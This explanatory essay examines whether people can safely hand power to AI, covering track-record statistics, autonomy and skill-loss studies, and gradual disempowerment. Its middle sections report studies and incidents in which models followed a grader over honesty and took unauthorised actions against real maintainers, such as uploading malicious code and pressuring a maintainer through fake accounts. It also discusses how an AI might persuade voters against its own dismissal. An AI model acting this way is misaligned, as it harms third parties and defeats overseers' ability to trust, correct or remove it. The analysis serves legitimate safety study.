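Lange thinks replacing one's own reasons with an AI's judgment is riskier than replacing them with a human expert's. People who know how often the AI is right may assume that it has considered everything they know. It may also give a wrong answer without the hesitation that might make a patient doubt a doctor. If it gives no reasons, a doctor who adopts its diagnosis gives up her own reasons and gets none in return.

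Someone therefore has to notice when one of the four exceptions applies, which is a reason for human oversight that doesn't depend on autonomy or democracy. Lange adds that experts who stay involved for this purpose will be less likely to lose their skills. But a radiologist who needs to overrule the AI once in a thousand scans will get little practice from doing so. She would keep her skill better by reading each scan before seeing the AI's answer, but that takes time, and Lange's rule doesn't require it.

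The argument for oversight also weakens as AI improves. A superintelligence would rarely overlook something its user knew, and only another AI could be comparably reliable. But the first exception would still apply, because nobody has validated any AI on how humanity should live. Under Lange's rule, people should therefore not defer to a superintelligence on that question. Lange thinks few current systems qualify for deference even on narrower questions, although some that read medical images come close.

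### What a clean record proves

Suppose an AI recommends treatments in 3,000 independent cases without a serious mistake. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of such a run would be

*0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05*

A higher failure rate would make the run even less likely, so people can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. In general, after *n* independent trials with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n* at that confidence level.

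A rate of 0.1% may still be too high for a system that everyone uses. An AI that made ten million recommendations a day could pass this test and still fail 10,000 times a day. Rare disasters are harder to rule out. To show from experience alone that an AI government had less than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year, people would need about 300 years without one.

The calculation also assumes the trials are independent. If the 3,000 cases are 30 situations repeated 100 times each, and the AI always responds to a situation the same way, the record counts as only 30 trials. The limit then rises from 0.1% to about 10%.

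The tested cases also have to resemble the ones that matter. A perfect record with adults is little evidence of how the AI would treat infants. Before a handover, people can test only an AI that doesn't yet have the power they are thinking of giving it, so even an enormous number of successful tests would leave out the most important case, which is how the AI behaves once it has that power.

Finally, somebody has to be able to recognise a failure. The violinist can eventually check the AI's forecasts of his salary and his regret, but not whether he would have had a better life as a doctor. Even a randomised trial can't show which lives go better until someone has decided what counts as better. If an AI concluded that humanity should give up jealousy, or have far fewer children and live for a thousand years, no event would show whether it was right, the way the day of an eclipse shows whether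 the prediction was right.

An AI's good record on vaccines is evidence about its knowledge of vaccines, but people need separate evidence about its values. Defenders of handover might say that an AI that is right about everything people can check is probably right about the rest. Goldman allows a similar inference, from an expert's proven skill to the probable skill of the people that expert has trained. This is reasonable for the factual part of a decision, but an AI could understand exactly what a world without jealousy would be like and still be wrong to want it.

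### Whether models do what they say they would do

Research from 2026 shows why neither asking current AI models nor watching how they behave is enough to learn their values.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models learn to seek high scores from their "grader", the automated process that scores their answers. A model that seeks high scores behaves the same as one that follows its developers' wishes, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell the two apart, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained copies of a model on invented documents. In some documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and company leaders preferred honesty. In others, these preferences were reversed. The copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing a task.

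| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when they said the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Together, the two columns suggest that the later version was mostly following the grader, although someone who saw only the last column would conclude that training had made the model more honest. OpenAI didn't release these versions of o3, which had received no safety training. Most of the experiments also involved writing code, so the figures don't apply directly to the assistants people use. But they show how an AI could build a perfect record of benevolent behavior without being benevolent. Such an AI would be most dangerous after a handover, when no grader had any power over it.

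Models' statements about themselves can also mislead. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models online. Anthropic first said that Claude had apparently believed the targets were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that explanation and regretted making "such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said".

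Anthropic had by then rerun parts of the most serious case, in which a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and that its reasoning was biased towards whatever allowed it to continue. The company found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task. Its checks before release hadn't warned of misbehaviour this serious.

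The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in its own testing that July. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says this caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

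In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the AISI incident in a simulation. They added to the model's notes up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Once they had added about four, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16, it still attacked in every run they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

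Six of the seven models the researchers compared, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, often attacked in situations where the models said that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, this gap between words and actions was clear in just three models. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, behaved better, but perhaps partly because it more often suspected that someone was testing its alignment.

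All of these were hacking exercises with the usual safeguards switched off, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Newer models also did better in Anthropic's own replays, taking severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The results suggest that a model can state the right principle in an interview and fail to apply it during a long task, as people often do. They don't suggest that the models secretly wished anyone harm. If the violinist asked his AI whether it would ever hide a letter from him, it might sincerely say no, but he could learn little from that answer about what it would do after six months of trying to keep him in medical school.

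Researchers can look for better evidence by studying a model's internal activity. In the Mythos 5 case, Anthropic found that this evidence "weakly suggested" a mismatch between what the model said and its internal state. AISI describes tests for misalignment as "still nascent" and harder than tests of ability, because they must show what a model will do when it has the chance to misbehave. Nothing available in 2026 would satisfy Alexander's condition, though a decade of research might change this.

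### Temporary and permanent loss of control

If people can't be sure about an AI before handing it power, they have a strong reason to keep the ability to dismiss it, but that ability protects them only to the extent that they can tell when to use it. Suppose a handover has a 90% chance of going well, which is worth +10, and a 10% chance of going badly, which is worth −20 (the numbers are invented). A permanent handover is then worth 7 on average. Now suppose people can take power back after a bad handover, and the disruption of doing so leaves them at −2. If they recognise a bad handover 80% of the time, the average rises to about 8.4. If they never recognise one, it stays at 7.

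*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates how much influence people have at a given time from how likely they are to lose it for good. A patient under a general anaesthetic has no influence over what happens to her but will almost certainly get it back. A country could be in the opposite position if its people still voted on everything the AI did but were steadily losing the ability to manage without it. The paper counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way of restoring it. Sienicki and Sienicki think people can have meaningful influence without supervising every action, as long as they can challenge decisions and change the AI's aims.

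By this definition, neither a ten-year handover nor heavy dependence on AI is permanent disempowerment. Critics who say that people could never recover have to explain why, and defenders who call a handover revocable have to explain how people would revoke it. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how people could keep formal authority but lose real influence, as institutions hand over one decision after another, each for a good reason, until nobody can challenge the result.

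The simplest way for people to lose the ability to take power back is to become dependent on the AI. Suppose engineers work for forty years, their ages are evenly spread, and nobody new learns to run the power grid without AI. After ten years, a quarter of the people who know how will have retired, and after twenty years, half. People could keep a legal right to dismiss the AI throughout, but exercising that right would cause blackouts.

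Persuasion would make this worse, even if the AI never lied. Before each vote on whether to keep it, people would ask it what would happen if they removed it. It could truthfully answer that hospitals would lose power and thousands would die. Its honest case for staying would get stronger as people became more dependent on it. A dishonest AI could be much more persuasive, and people would have few independent experts left to contradict it.

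People also need institutions that can carry out a decision to dismiss the AI. Someone has to count the votes, rule on disputes and command the police. If the AI does all of these jobs, people can remove it only if it cooperates. A benevolent AI might refuse for the voters' own good if it expected many of them to die as a result of their decision.

### Time limits, stages and several AIs

One safeguard is to make the AI's authority expire unless people renew it. The Roman republic limited its dictators to six months, and the limit held for about three centuries. The Senate, the consuls and an army of citizens were still in place when a dictator's term ended. The limit failed when Sulla and then Julius Caesar commanded armies loyal to them personally. A time limit on an AI would also depend on which other institutions still worked when the term ended.

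A country could test whether it can still take power back by running the grid, the courts and the hospitals without the AI for one week a year. Some services would be slower and some patients might die who would otherwise have lived, so the country would face constant pressure to shorten or skip the test. But if it couldn't get through the week, it would learn that it could no longer dismiss the AI in practice, even if it still had the right to.

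Staged delegation means giving the AI one area at a time and adding more as its record improves. It might start with air traffic and later take on hospital budgets. This limits the damage from an early mistake and lets people test the AI with some real power. Staging works less well against an AI that behaves well only while someone is grading it, because such an AI would pass every stage until the last. Small risks also add up across stages. If each of ten stages has an independent 5% chance of becoming irreversible, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. People could reduce this risk by taking back each area for a while and managing without the AI before starting the next stage.

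Using several AIs would help people judge whether any one of them was right, but only if the AIs made different mistakes. Goldman illustrates this with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Even a thousand followers agreeing with him would be no further evidence that he is right. More generally, a second expert's agreement is evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

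Suppose two AIs each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 95% of the time:

| When the first AI is wrong, how often the second is wrong too | Chance they are right when they agree |
|---|---|
| 5% (their mistakes are unrelated) | 99.7% |
| 20% | 98.9% |
| 60% | 96.9% |
| 100% (one copies the other) | 95% |

The models in Järviniemi and colleagues' comparison came from competing companies, yet most showed the same gap between what they said and what they did. That is a reason to expect results like those in the lower rows of the table on questions about values. Developers could try to make AIs less alike by using different training material and methods, though they might have to accept that some would be less capable.

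Having several AIs would also make it easier to take power back from one of them, because another could run the grid in the meantime. But people would still depend on AIs as a group. If the AIs found it easier to bargain with one another than with people, dismissing one might change very little.

### Mistakes that human control could make permanent

Defenders of handover can reply that keeping people in charge locks in mistakes too. Human governments upheld slavery for thousands of years, and people who control a superintelligence could use it to make their own errors last. A dictator with an obedient AI army and police force wouldn't need soldiers or taxpayers to cooperate, and if the AI cured ageing, he might never die. Only an AI that was free to refuse his orders might be able to stop him.

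The risk of a dictator is a serious objection to any plan that requires only human control, without specifying which people will have it. It is a weaker argument for permanently handing power to AI, which would also put power beyond challenge. People's protection in both cases is their ability to correct whoever is in charge, so this risk is a reason to divide power among many people and to let AIs refuse some orders.

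The reply also applies to ordinary voters, who might dismiss an AI that was serving them well. In the example with invented numbers, suppose voters caught 80% of the bad AIs but also permanently dismissed more than about 13% of the sound ones. The power to dismiss an AI would then do more harm than good on average. People who distrust experts, or who panic after a single accident, could easily make mistakes that often.

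Voters who have dismissed a sound AI can change their minds, as Americans did when they wrote Prohibition into their constitution in 1919 and repealed it in 1933. Changing their minds would not bring back the people who had died because of the mistake. Handing power to an AI by mistake would also lead to deaths, and if the handover were permanent, voters could not reverse it.

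## What relying on AI does to people's judgement and agency

Voters can correct a mistake about AI only if they can still think without it. Defenders of a benevolent AI expect good help to leave people freer, as glasses do, while critics expect it to weaken people's ability to choose. Researchers can test both claims, but much of the evidence so far concerns bad help. An AI that tells a man his neighbours are spying on him harms him because it is wrong, and a better AI wouldn't do it. But a better AI might make the problem worse for a man who can no longer decide anything alone after twenty years of excellent advice.

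### Disempowerment in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of ordinary AI use, comes mainly from Anthropic. It used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. It defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't true to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values.

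A transcript rarely reveals what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. Anthropic's summary gives these rates:

| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Values | The user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
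| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The risk was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

These are rates per conversation, so they don't measure how many people are affected. If conversations with severe potential to create false beliefs were spread randomly across users, about a third of people who have ten conversations a week, or 520 a year, would have at least one such conversation in a year. These conversations are probably concentrated among far fewer people, who have them repeatedly. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow anyone over time.

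Signs of actual harm were rarer. About 1 conversation in 2,100 contained evidence that someone had adopted a false belief and acted on it, and about 1 in 5,600 that someone had acted against their own values. Typically, users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following an AI's advice may never tell it.

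Claude seldom pushed anyone into this. Users asked what to do or say, and Claude told them. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for this got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that people had judged or acted against their own values. But people who had come to believe something false still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know it was false. A company that relied on ratings would therefore miss these false beliefs, though it would notice the messages users regretted.

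Disempowerment potential rose in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, but one possibility is that the kind of user who leaves ratings changed. They also can't establish from a study of this design that Claude caused anyone's false beliefs, since some of these people might have reached the same conclusions alone or with a friend's encouragement.

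A conversation with an AI can also make beliefs more accurate. In a randomised experiment, Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024) asked about 2,200 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had an AI either argue against it with evidence or chat about something else. The arguments reduced belief in the theory by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later, so the AI empowered people by Sharma and colleagues' definition.

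The definition covers harm from bad help much better than harm from good help. Suppose the violinist follows an AI's advice in every decision for twenty years, and the advice is always accurate and faithful to his values. His beliefs are true and his actions fit his values, so by the definition he isn't disempowered, even if he could no longer choose a flat without the AI. Sharma and colleagues accept this, saying that neither deferring to someone nor losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars once one has GPS, necessarily disempowers a person. That is reasonable for navigation, but less reassuring if the lost skill is noticing when the adviser has gone wrong.

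### Testing the assistants

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested how assistants behave, using 3,000 requests that an AI wrote in the voice of imaginary users. Another AI scored the replies of 25 models out of ten for six kinds of behaviour:

| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does |
|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves something important out of a request |
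| Avoid value manipulation | Cares more about something odd, such as palindromes, than about money |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a long paragraph, without asking for a check |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision and promises to act on the answer |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance on a problem, without the answer |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes that the model become, say, a romantic partner or a financial adviser |

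In one test, a statistics student wanted help working out why a figure kept falling. One model scored ten for replying with a question about what the figure measured and a suggested experiment, while another scored zero for a correct reply that simply explained the answer.

The models gave low to moderate support for agency, and more capable models weren't consistently better. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation, which means they were the most likely to steer the palindrome lover back towards the money. The benchmark can't show why, but training a model to care about people's long-term good may make it less likely to accept a preference that looks bad for them. If so, the result is a small example of the conflict between benevolence and respect for a person's own aims.

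Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that some of the scoring is open to dispute. An experienced user may prefer a quick guess to a clarifying question. The test about major decisions also assumes that today's models shouldn't settle them in a short exchange. A superintelligence might be competent to do so, and the case for leaving the decision to the user would then rest on the idea that people should be the source of their own actions. The benchmark measures only what assistants say, so researchers would need randomised trials, which Sturgeon and colleagues call for, to find out whether a high-scoring assistant leaves its users more capable.

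### Skills lost and gained

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In the three months before the centres introduced an AI that highlights possible growths, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without the AI.

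The study compared results before and after the AI was introduced, so something other than the AI may have caused the drop. The patients may have differed, and the doctors did many more examinations in the second period, which may have tired them. The result is worrying enough to justify a randomised trial, but it doesn't prove that three months with an AI reduces a doctor's skill by a fifth.

Even if the AI caused the whole drop, patients as a group might still gain from it. A 2023 review of 21 randomised trials found that AI of this kind raised detection from about 36% to 44% when it was on. If doctors find adenomas in 8 percentage points more examinations with the AI and 6 points fewer without it, patients benefit overall as long as the AI is on in more than 43% of examinations (6 ÷ 14). This assumes that doctors who have lost some skill get the full benefit of the AI. A hospital with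 a reliable system would probably accept the loss of skill. A country that wants to be able to stop using its AI should worry more about the 6-point loss, because it would then depend on doctors who had become less skilled.

Experiments in education allow firmer conclusions about cause. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned classes with nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school pupils to practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a version designed to give hints, or with no AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the hinting version by 127%. On a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the hinting version did about as well as that group. But the ordinary chatbot got about half the problems wrong, so its mistakes may have caused part of the harm.

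Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete a task with an unfamiliar programming tool and randomly gave half of them an AI that could write correct code for the whole task. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. Within the AI group, people who asked the AI to explain ideas tended to do better than those who let it write everything. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn.

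AI can also teach better than people do. Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) had 194 Harvard physics students learn one topic from a specially designed AI tutor and another in a well-run class, in random order. The students learned more than twice as much from the tutor, in less time. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves made over seven decades by professional players of the board game Go. After programs became superhuman in 2016, the professionals' moves became better and more original. This is another before-and-after comparison, but it is encouraging because players can't consult a program during a match, so they had learned something from the programs that they could use alone.

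The Go players have a reason to understand the program's moves because they study with it and then have to play without it, whereas the programmers could finish their task without understanding the code. On this evidence, to preserve people's skills, an AI would have to leave them some of the work, even when doing it all would be quicker and more accurate. The drawback is that a programmer with a deadline may want working code rather than a lesson.

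None of these experiments measured how well people run their own lives, a skill for which there is no agreed test, and the randomised ones lasted months at most. Someone who always asks an AI whether to take a job could plausibly either get worse at judging jobs or, like the Go players, learn from the AI's reasons and get better.

### Whether autonomy makes people happier

Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan began developing in the 1970s, holds that people everywhere need autonomy, competence and close relationships to do well. In this theory, people act autonomously when they act for reasons they accept as their own, even if others helped them decide. The violinist would be acting autonomously if he studied medicine because his father's arguments convinced him, but not if he did it to escape his father's anger.

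By the same reasoning, a person who gladly follows an AI's advice can be fully autonomous. Evidence for the theory is therefore a strong objection to an AI that overrules people, but a much weaker one to an AI they choose to obey. The need for competence may be harder for a helpful AI to respect, because people feel competent when they manage something difficult, and the AI could always have done it for them.

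Autonomy is associated with well-being outside the West too, though critics have long suspected that it matters mainly to Westerners. In 2003, Valery Chirkov, Ryan and colleagues asked 559 people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States why they followed various customs, some individualist and some centred on the family or group. In all four countries, people who followed customs for reasons of their own had higher well-being than people who felt pressured to follow them. Shi Yu and colleagues (2018) combined 36 samples from the United States and East Asia and found a correlation of 0.46 between autonomy and well-being, with no reliable difference between the regions.

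Correlations like these can't show that autonomy causes well-being. Happy people may simply feel freer, or a good job may provide both. The most famous experiment is Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin's 1976 study of an American nursing home. They encouraged residents of one floor to make their own decisions and gave each a plant to look after. They told residents of another floor that the staff would take care of everything, including the plants. Three weeks later, the first group was happier and more active. Fewer of them had died after eighteen months, but once the researchers corrected a statistical error, that difference could have been due to chance. Langer and Rodin also assigned whole floors rather than individuals, so some other difference between the floors might explain the results.

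In a smaller experiment by Richard Schulz, students visited residents of a retirement home. Some residents could decide when the visits took place and how long they lasted, while others only knew the times in advance. Both groups did better than residents whose visitors came at random. When Schulz and Barbara Hanusa checked on them after the visits had ended, both groups had declined and were doing worse than the rest. The numbers were small, but the results suggest that control which someone else can withdraw may leave people worse off than never having had it, a risk even under a benevolent ruler.

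People can also have autonomy without making every choice themselves. Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (1999) gave word puzzles to children aged seven to nine. White American children worked hardest at puzzles they had picked themselves, while Asian American children worked hardest when they believed their mothers had picked them. Deci and Ryan's followers can answer that these children had made their mothers' wishes their own. That reconciles the results with the theory, but it also means designers can't use the theory to decide how many decisions an AI should leave to people. Nor does the theory settle whether agency is a good to weigh against others or a limit on what an AI may do. A Kantian would object to taking away people's autonomy even if surveys found they were just as happy without it.

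### When institutions no longer need people

People could also lose control of society even while AI gives each of them excellent help. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe in more detail the loss of leverage that Ball and Teslo fear. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they can't run without people. Firms need workers, and customers with wages to spend, and a song or an idea spreads only if people pass it on. Elections and laws matter too, but powerful people take them seriously because of this dependence.

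Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages. A strike that stops half of those wages would cost it 40% of its revenue, so it would have to negotiate. If AI companies came to supply 90% of revenue and wages only 10%, the same strike would cost the government 5%, and it could wait. It would also have more reason to listen to the AI companies than to the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues add that people's losses of power reinforce one another. People who have lost economic power would normally turn to the state for protection, but the state also depends on them less, and AI systems increasingly produce the news and arguments they would use to organise.

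This could happen even if no AI deceived anyone or seized power, and each faithfully served the firm or ministry that used it. Benevolence towards individual users wouldn't prevent it either. A kind and honest assistant might help a worker retrain, find cheaper housing and write to a politician, but the politician would no longer need to read the letter.

Sharma and colleagues suggest an intermediate stage in which teams of people and AIs outcompete people working alone. If the human members have handed over their judgement to the AIs, more and more important work will still be credited to people but reflect values that none of them holds.

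In the online discussion of the paper, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt was sceptical that this would happen if developers could easily make each AI do what its user intends. People would still own property and have votes, and their AIs could warn them of the danger and help them act on the warning. This is a strong reply to the idea that humanity would gradually lose power without noticing. It is weaker if everyone notices but whoever stops first would lose out to the rest, as with the skippers in the fishery. Kulveit and colleagues expect that kind of competition, which an AI's warning wouldn't remove.

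There is some historical evidence for each side. Governments that live on oil revenue often ignore their citizens, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners do well in many countries whose economies don't need their work, because they vote and because younger people expect to grow old. These cases suggest that strong institutions can outlast the economic dependence on citizens that helped create them. But Norway still needs its people to staff its army and police, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state needs almost nobody.

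The critics' reply also leaves open which people would keep control. If AIs faithfully serve their owners and a few people own most of the AIs, most people would lose power even though humanity as a whole would not.

### What experts and companies think of these risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks over the five years to 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings and reasons, read one another's, and revise their answers. A risk counted as catastrophic if it led to harm such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy.

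The experts estimated that AI-driven concentration of power and wealth had an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe under current policies, and an 11% chance if governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions. They rated its expected severity at 3.47 out of 5, just below the highest rating, 3.49. They ranked overreliance on AI 20th out of 24 risks for severity, but eighth among the risks that concerned them most. Even with precautions, they gave every risk at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. This includes the loss of human agency, which covers both handing key decisions to AI and becoming "cognitively enfeebled".

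Overreliance may rank low partly because of how the study defined severity. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including death, financial loss and damage to democracy, but had no category for people becoming less able to run their own lives. If everyone slowly stopped making their own decisions but stayed healthy and prosperous, the scale would register little harm. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have weighed concerns the scale doesn't fully capture. The five-year limit also captures sudden disasters better than slow decline. One expert chose loss of agency as a top concern because the best chances to avoid the worst outcomes might come in those five years, before people depend on AI too much to turn it off.

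The percentages are opinions and are probably high. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, many of whom had volunteered, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The ranking is probably more informative than the percentages.

Large companies seldom mention overreliance on AI or loss of human agency in public. Saeri, Graham and colleagues searched the annual reports and other public documents of the world's 100 largest listed companies, and a sample of smaller ones, for *Unmitigated?* (2026). Of the top 100, six acknowledged overreliance and four acknowledged loss of human agency, while 41 acknowledged that AI could discriminate unfairly. None acknowledged the concentration of power. Companies may discuss more in private than they publish. They also have more to fear from discrimination, which can lead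 to lawsuits, than from customers who gradually stop making their own decisions and keep paying for the assistant.
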